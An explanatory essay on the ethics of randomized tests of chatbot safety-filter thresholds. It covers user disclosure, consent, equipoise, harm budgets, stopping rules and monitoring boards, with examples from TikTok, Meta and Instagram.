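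The damage to Anthropic went far beyond the 2%, and a measure such as new subscriptions per arm would not have detected it. The same could happen when testing a filter. If people learn from a screenshot that a chatbot answers some customers' medical questions and refuses others', users in both arms may lose confidence in it, and comparing the arms may not reveal that loss.

### Would telling people spoil the test?

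Telling users which arm of the experiment they are in would probably distort the results. Someone who knew they had the looser filter might try riskier requests, and someone with the stricter one might leave before it refused anything. People seeking harmful answers would also know which accounts to use.

If both arms receive the same notice that a test is under way, the comparison between them remains fair, although the results then describe people who know about the test. The Belmont Report says that in many cases researchers can invite people to take part in a study and tell them that they will not reveal some of its features until the end. The report allows this incomplete disclosure only if the research needs it, the undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and there is a plan to inform people afterwards when appropriate. It also warns researchers not to confuse disclosure that would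 invalidate a study with disclosure that would merely inconvenience them.

By that standard, secrecy is easier to justify for some measures than others. A nurse who asks about drug doses will probably ask the same question whether or not she has seen a notice, so a count of wrongful refusals should barely change. A notice would affect measures of misuse more, because announcing a looser weapons filter would invite people to look for it. A company could announce that it was testing refusals without naming the category of harm.

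A company has several forms of notice to choose from.

| Form of notice | What users learn | Likely effect on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence in the terms of service | The company may run tests | Almost none, since few people read the terms |
| Notice inside the product | A test of refusals is under way | Some people may probe the filter or open extra accounts |
| Opt-out before assignment | The same, and how to decline | People who seek harmful answers may leave the sample |
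| Opt-in | The purpose, risks and length of the test | Volunteers are few and unlike other users |
| Publication afterwards | What the company did and found | None during the test |

An opt-out need not bias the comparison if the company offers it before assigning anyone to an arm. If people can leave later, those blocked by the stricter filter will be the most likely to go, and the two groups will no longer be alike. Even an early opt-out can make rare harms harder to measure. In an earlier example, a test needed 471,000 conversations per arm to detect a fall from 10 to 5 harmful answers per 100,000. Suppose only a few users opt out, but they would have received 30% of the harmful answers. The rates among the remaining users are then about 7 and 3.5 per 100,000, and the test needs about 673,000 conversations per arm. The largest chatbots have enough conversations to run the larger test and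 still let people opt out.

Opt-in tests need a much larger pool of users. When Foote and colleagues invited Reddit users to talk to their chatbots, about 12% responded. At that rate, a company would have to invite about 7.9 million people to fill both arms of the original test if each volunteer had one conversation. Very few people planning a fraud would volunteer to have their conversations studied, so the test would underestimate the harm rate in both arms. Volunteers are much more useful for finding wrongful refusals, since a chemist who is tired of being wrongly refused has a good reason to join.

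Opt-in also suits tests that expose participants to more than minimal risk, such as changes to how a chatbot responds to people in distress. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication*, a review of methods for health researchers, notes that people in A/B tests on social media rarely know about them. For tests that involve sensitive subjects or that people might consider deceptive, it recommends using a platform the researchers control, where they can obtain consent or explain the study at the end.

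Explaining a test afterwards avoids most of these difficulties, and OkCupid did so even after showing users false scores. A chatbot company could tell users that they had been in a test and let them look up which group they were in. For tests on sensitive subjects, a public report would be safer than individual messages, because a note about someone's conversations on suicide could upset them or be seen by another person who shares the device. Meyer praises the game company Riot Games for being unusually open about its experiments on reducing harassment among players, which it also runs without individual consent. A public report on a filter test could give the dates, the number of users, the categories of harm and the results for both kinds of error, while leaving out the exact threshold and any successful methods of attack.

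When a company can't ask users in advance, someone else should judge the risk for them. Meyer argues that the people who design a study are too invested in it to do this well, and that a board made up entirely of company insiders has a similar weakness. She notes that university boards must include at least one person from outside the institution, and that a company could do the same while protecting its commercial secrets. Such boards sometimes approve studies they should reject and reject studies they should approve, and they rarely check whether researchers do what they promised. But an outside member could at least ask whether the company is withholding information from users because the test requires it or because telling them would be embarrassing.

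A company can tell users when a filter has acted, even if it doesn't announce the experiment. A message saying that the chatbot declined a request, or that another model wrote the answer, doesn't reveal that other users have a different threshold. The exception is an experiment that tests the effect of the message by showing it to one group and not the other. Users in the second group would believe they were getting the normal product when they weren't, so a company should need a much better reason to run that experiment than to compare two thresholds.

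## Is it fair to give some users a weaker filter?

Even if every user agrees to take part, a filter test needs further justification to be fair. People outside the test may be harmed without having agreed to it, and a child or someone too distressed to weigh the risk may be unable to consent. Medical researchers have a similar problem when they assign treatments at random, and they usually justify doing so by their uncertainty about which treatment is better.

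### Uncertainty among experts

Researchers call this uncertainty equipoise. If doctors already know that one treatment is better, they should give it to everyone in the trial. Freedman (1987), in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, argued that the usual equipoise requirement was too strict. It required the evidence for the two treatments to balance exactly, so a researcher's hunch or the results from the first pair of patients could make a trial unethical. Hardly any trial would meet this requirement, because people usually test a treatment when they have some reason to think it will work.

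Freedman proposed a weaker condition, clinical equipoise, under which a trial is ethical if informed members of the expert community honestly disagree about which treatment is better, or soon will, and the trial is likely to settle the disagreement. The people running the trial may prefer one treatment, as long as they accept that competent colleagues prefer the other. They should stop the trial once the evidence is so strong that no open-minded expert who had seen it would still choose the worse treatment.

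Many filter tests fail the requirement that a trial be able to settle the experts' disagreement. With 47,000 conversations per arm, a company can learn whether a looser filter halves over-refusal, but not whether it doubles a rare harm. If the experts disagree about the harm, such a test exposes people to a possibly worse filter without resolving the disagreement.

Equipoise doesn't transfer perfectly to filters. In a drug trial, the patient who takes the risk may also benefit, but with a looser filter, a nurse may get her answer while a stranger is harmed. It is also less clear who counts as an expert. A company's product staff have an interest in fewer refusals, so the disagreement about which filter is better should also exist among outsiders, such as emergency doctors, child-safety specialists and fraud investigators.

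### Three filters under the same test

Suppose a filter blocks many harmless questions about medicines, and a company wants to try a looser threshold. Some doctors might welcome the change because patients and carers need to know about doses, while others might worry about overdoses. This disagreement looks like clinical equipoise, at least for users as a whole.

It may still fail for one group of users. In the invented example below, 2,000 of 100,000 users have recently mentioned self-harm. A harmful answer is 200 times as bad as a wrong refusal (L = 200c in the earlier notation).

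| Users | Current filter | Looser filter |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 who mentioned self-harm | 20 wrong refusals, 3 harmful answers: 620c | 4 wrong refusals, 6 harmful answers: 1,204c |
| 98,000 others | 980 wrong refusals, 1 harmful answer: 1,180c | 196 wrong refusals, 2 harmful answers: 596c |
| Everyone | 1,000 wrong refusals, 4 harmful answers: 1,800c | 200 wrong refusals, 8 harmful answers: 1,800c |

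The totals are equal, so an expert who saw only the bottom row would have no reason to prefer either filter. But the looser one is about twice as bad for the people at risk and about half as bad for everyone else. A company that knew these numbers would keep the current filter for the 2,000 at risk and loosen it for the rest, without needing an experiment. In practice it has only rough estimates, which is a reason to test the looser filter only on the larger group. Freedman allows for this when he notes that results may end equipoise for a definable subgroup before they end it for everyone.

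Tightening a self-harm filter seems easier to defend, since the new version is meant to be safer. But a stricter filter might also cut off someone who was talking about self-harm instead of acting on it, or block a parent who wants to know the warning signs. Clinicians could reasonably disagree about whether it would help, so users who keep the current filter aren't clearly losing anything. If the results show a clear benefit, those users are missing out on it, and the company should give everyone the stricter filter without waiting for the planned end date.

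It is unfair to remove a filter for some users when experts agree that it works. Medicine has a similar long-running dispute over trials that give some patients a placebo even though an effective treatment exists. *The Ethics of Placebo-Controlled Trials* (2001) describes one camp that considers placebo groups necessary for sound results and another that opposes them on principle. A company might likewise argue that it needs an unfiltered group to measure how much its filter helps. Unless the harm is mild, such as profanity, that uncertainty is a poor reason to remove the filter, especially when the company can have the model generate the unfiltered answers without showing them to users.

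### Answering requests the company would otherwise refuse

*RAW* points out that testing refusals is ethically awkward because a company can only learn what a looser policy does by deliberately answering risky requests it would otherwise have refused. The company can't avoid this by choosing safer requests, because both filters already answer those.

The main reply applies Meyer's argument about untested changes to a company's existing threshold. Someone may have picked that threshold from a chart of benchmark scores, and since then it has blocked help that some people needed and let through some answers that hurt others. If a looser filter adds 2 harmful answers per 100,000 users, releasing it untested to 100 million people adds about 2,000, while testing it on 500,000 people adds about 10.

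Delay also leaves people unprotected. In April 2024 Meta introduced a filter that blurs nude images in Instagram's private messages. Firstpost reports that internal emails in a US lawsuit appear to show executives discussing the danger to minors in 2018. A randomized test in 2018 would have left half the participants without the filter, but the other half would have had it years earlier.

This reply is convincing only while the company doesn't know which threshold is better. It doesn't justify answering a request that the company is confident it should refuse. It is also weaker for a safeguard that is ready to release, because the company could give it to everyone.

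### What platforms have done

Social media companies have kept some content or users outside their protective systems to measure those systems. Meta publicly describes a practice it calls integrity holdouts, in which it leaves up a small share of rule-breaking content for up to seven days, then enforces its rules as usual. It says it never delays action on severe violations such as child exploitation imagery.

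Meta holds out posts rather than people, so the exposure is spread among users and nobody has a weaker filter all the time. The seven-day limit may protect readers less than it seems to, since much of a post's audience can see it within those seven days. In Nextdoor's first trial, described earlier, a filter that acted only after a user report reduced views of offensive comments by just 12%. The method also works badly for chatbots, because a company can't take back an answer the way it can take down a post after a week.

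In 2021, TikTok changed its recommendation algorithm to break up long runs of videos on subjects such as sadness and extreme dieting. A confidential company document, reported by Bloomberg in August 2026, shows that TikTok kept about 10% of its US users, roughly 15 million people, on the old version. According to The Next Web's *TikTok kept a safety fix from 15 million US users "by design"*, the company wanted to know whether the safer feed made people use the app less, and the test ran for up to a year.

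The group included minors. In January 2022, TikTok's system randomly selected the account of a 16-year-old in New York, who died by suicide the following month. TikTok later reviewed the 7,563 videos he had watched in his last two weeks. About 73% had themes such as sadness or personal struggles, and nearly 10% broke the platform's rules. We can't tell from one case whether the safeguard would have changed what happened to him.

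The document's explanation for the decision was "a delicate balance across safety and the ability to measure impact on ...", or daily active users (quoted in Carville, 2026, *Senators demand answers from TikTok About 'depraved' experiment*). TikTok confirmed in a court filing that some users may keep the "original experience" during its tests, but denied that this makes the platform less safe for them (Claims Journal, 2026, *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens*). It has described the 2022 test as routine and says it has since refined its methods.

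Withholding the new algorithm from 10% of TikTok's US users would be reasonable if experts had doubted that it helped. But the company had already given it to the other 90%, which suggests that it had decided the algorithm did help. And if the test measured only how much people used the app, it could not have settled any disagreement about safety. The two senators who wrote to TikTok in August 2026 made a similar distinction. In the letter, published by Senator Blackburn's office (2026), they accepted that testing whether a safeguard works is common practice but objected that TikTok had seemed fixated on engagement. They also asked what the test had found about the safeguard's effect, whether TikTok had assessed the risks beforehand, and whether it had considered leaving minors out.

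The size of the group is hard to defend even on TikTok's terms. Suppose 60% of users normally return the next day. Holding out 15 million people would give an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 0.04 percentage points. Holding out 1.8 million would give the same chance of detecting a change of about 0.1 points, which is still tiny. The company's own document recommended holding out less than 1% of users for seven days, and noted that even 1% would leave at least 1.8 million Americans without the update. A former leader of a TikTok safety team told Bloomberg that the group was too large and that the test should have excluded minors and content such as suicide videos.

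New York's attorney general alleges that in 2023 thousands of TikTok users, including children, turned on a tool called Algo Refresh to reset their recommendations, and that TikTok gave some of them a version that did nothing. This part of the state's lawsuit became public in October 2026 (Novak Jones, 2026, *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges*). The complaint quotes an employee who objected that the feature was about transparency and control, and that "a placebo group completely conflicts with that." TikTok has broadly denied New York's allegations.

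Even if experts had no idea whether the tool worked, that uncertainty (equipoise) would not justify this test, because the users had asked for protection and believed they had it. The chatbot equivalent would be a parental control that did nothing for a random share of families.

### Who takes part, and what they can be given

The simplest safeguard is to leave minors and users flagged as at risk on whichever filter the company thinks is safest for them. This will be imperfect, because companies often have to guess a user's age. If 5% of 500,000 participants are minors and the company identifies 80% of them, 5,000 will still be in the test.

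Excluding users also reduces statistical power. If the company excludes the 5% of users who would have received 60% of the harmful answers, it needs about 2.4 times as many users to detect the same proportional change in harm. The results won't apply to the people it left out, so it shouldn't give them the looser filter just because the test went well for others. It can still learn something about them from shadow tests and replay.

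The company should also set a minimum standard and randomize only between filters that meet it. For example, each filter might have to withstand a red team and keep the forecast harm rate below a fixed limit. If the current filter fails, the company should repair it for everyone rather than keep it running as a control. This rule makes the filters being compared more similar, so the experiment needs more users. If it halves the difference the company planned to test, the experiment will need about four times as many.

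### A budget for extra harm

Before the test, the company should estimate how much harm the looser filter will add and set a maximum. Suppose it plans to give the filter to 500,000 users and expects 2 extra harmful events per 100,000. The expected cost is

500,000 × 2 / 100,000 = 10 extra events.

Whether 10 additional events are acceptable depends on what they are. Ten more crude insults might be acceptable if the experiment helps fix a filter that blocks thousands of harmless questions, but ten more answers that help people hurt themselves probably would not be. The limit for answers that help with weapons of mass destruction should be zero.

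The actual number of events will also vary by chance, usually between 4 and 17, and the forecast may be wrong. If the best estimate is 2 extra events per 100,000 users but 5 is still possible, a cautious company would use the higher figure, and its budget of 10 events would then allow only 200,000 users in the test. A test of a stricter filter needs a budget too, because refusing to answer a question about a safe dose can also hurt someone.

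A small budget makes it very hard to measure the harm itself. If the current filter causes 10 events per 100,000 users and the looser one causes 12, a test with 500,000 users in each arm has only about a 16% chance of detecting the increase. The table shows how many extra events a test must cause, on average, to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase.

| Harm rate under the looser filter | Expected extra events |
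|---|---|
| 1.2 times the current rate | 86 |
| 2 times | 24 |
| 5 times | 12 |
| 10 times | 10 |

These numbers don't depend on how rare the harm is. A small increase takes more extra events to detect because the test has to be so much larger. If the company allows at most 10 extra events, it could reliably detect only a tenfold increase, so it can't promise that the test will show whether the looser filter is safe. Before the test, it needs good evidence about harm from red teams and replay. The live test is then justified only if the remaining disagreement is about something the test can settle, such as whether honest users stop giving up after a refusal.

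Comparing the arms only inside the score band achieves the same statistical power with less of the budget, which protects people as well as saving money. In the earlier example of this method, it would have cut the expected number of extra harmful answers from about 31 to about 11.

### Who can stop the test

A company that stops the test as soon as the looser arm is 10 events ahead, when the budget appears to be used up, may be reacting to chance. With about 50 events in each arm and a check after every event, the looser arm would reach that lead about a third of the time even if the filters were equally safe. The sequential tests described earlier control this risk. The company should set their cut-offs in advance and require less evidence to stop for harm than to declare success. It should also commit to pausing immediately after a confirmed case of the most serious kind, regardless of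 the statistics.

These rules slow testing. A false alarm interrupts the test of a filter that is no more harmful than the old one, and a single serious case can stop a good filter, because such cases also occur under the old filter.

Someone without a stake in the release should apply the rules. Medical trials often have a data-monitoring committee that is independent of the researchers and is the only group to see the results while the trial is running. For a filter test, the committee might include a psychiatrist, a child-safety specialist and a statistician. It would need the counts from each arm, access to the conversations behind them, and the power to switch everyone back to the stricter filter.

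Freedman doubted that such committees settle the ethics by themselves. He thought they help keep a trial free of bias, but that doctors who agree not to know the results are avoiding information their patients need. A company could misuse a board in the same way, by asking it to watch for problems while giving it poor data or no authority.

A board also makes decisions more slowly than software. If a four-week test is expected to cause 10 extra events, waiting a week for the next meeting allows 2 or 3 more, and perhaps many more if the filter is worse than expected. The company should therefore let an automatic rule pause the test and leave the board to decide whether to restart it. Reading private conversations intrudes on users' privacy, so the board should see only the ones it needs, with names removed.

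### After the test

After the test, the company still has a responsibility to the people who had the worse filter. It should check what happened to those who received harmful answers, correct dangerous advice where it can, and offer support if that won't expose something private. Such reviews can come late. TikTok compiled its report on the New York teenager in March 2023, more than a year after he died and only after journalists had asked about teen safety, according to The Next Web.

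To follow up, the company must keep some conversations longer and pay people to read them. It should search equally hard in both arms, or it will find more harm in the arm it searched more. It won't find most third parties, since it rarely knows who they are.

Finally, the company should publish its findings, including how many people each figure covers. In 2021, Meta announced safety features for teenagers on Instagram, including reminders to take a break from the app. SBS quotes a favorable early test result of more than 90% from that announcement, but the figure covered only teenagers who had set the reminders. Michigan Public (2026) reports that, according to an internal document shown in court, 1.8% of teens were using the feature at one point. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, testified that the low figure stopped mattering when the feature became the default in late 2024. But a parent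 who read only the first figure in 2021 could easily have thought that most teenagers were using the reminders.

Publishing a test's results doesn't reduce its statistical power, but preparing them safely takes time, and the company may have to fix a weakness before describing it. A company that expects lawsuits may also prefer not to run the test at all. If the company announced the plan, the exclusions and the harm budget before assigning any users, it would be less tempted to hide a bad result, but attackers would also learn that a looser filter was coming.
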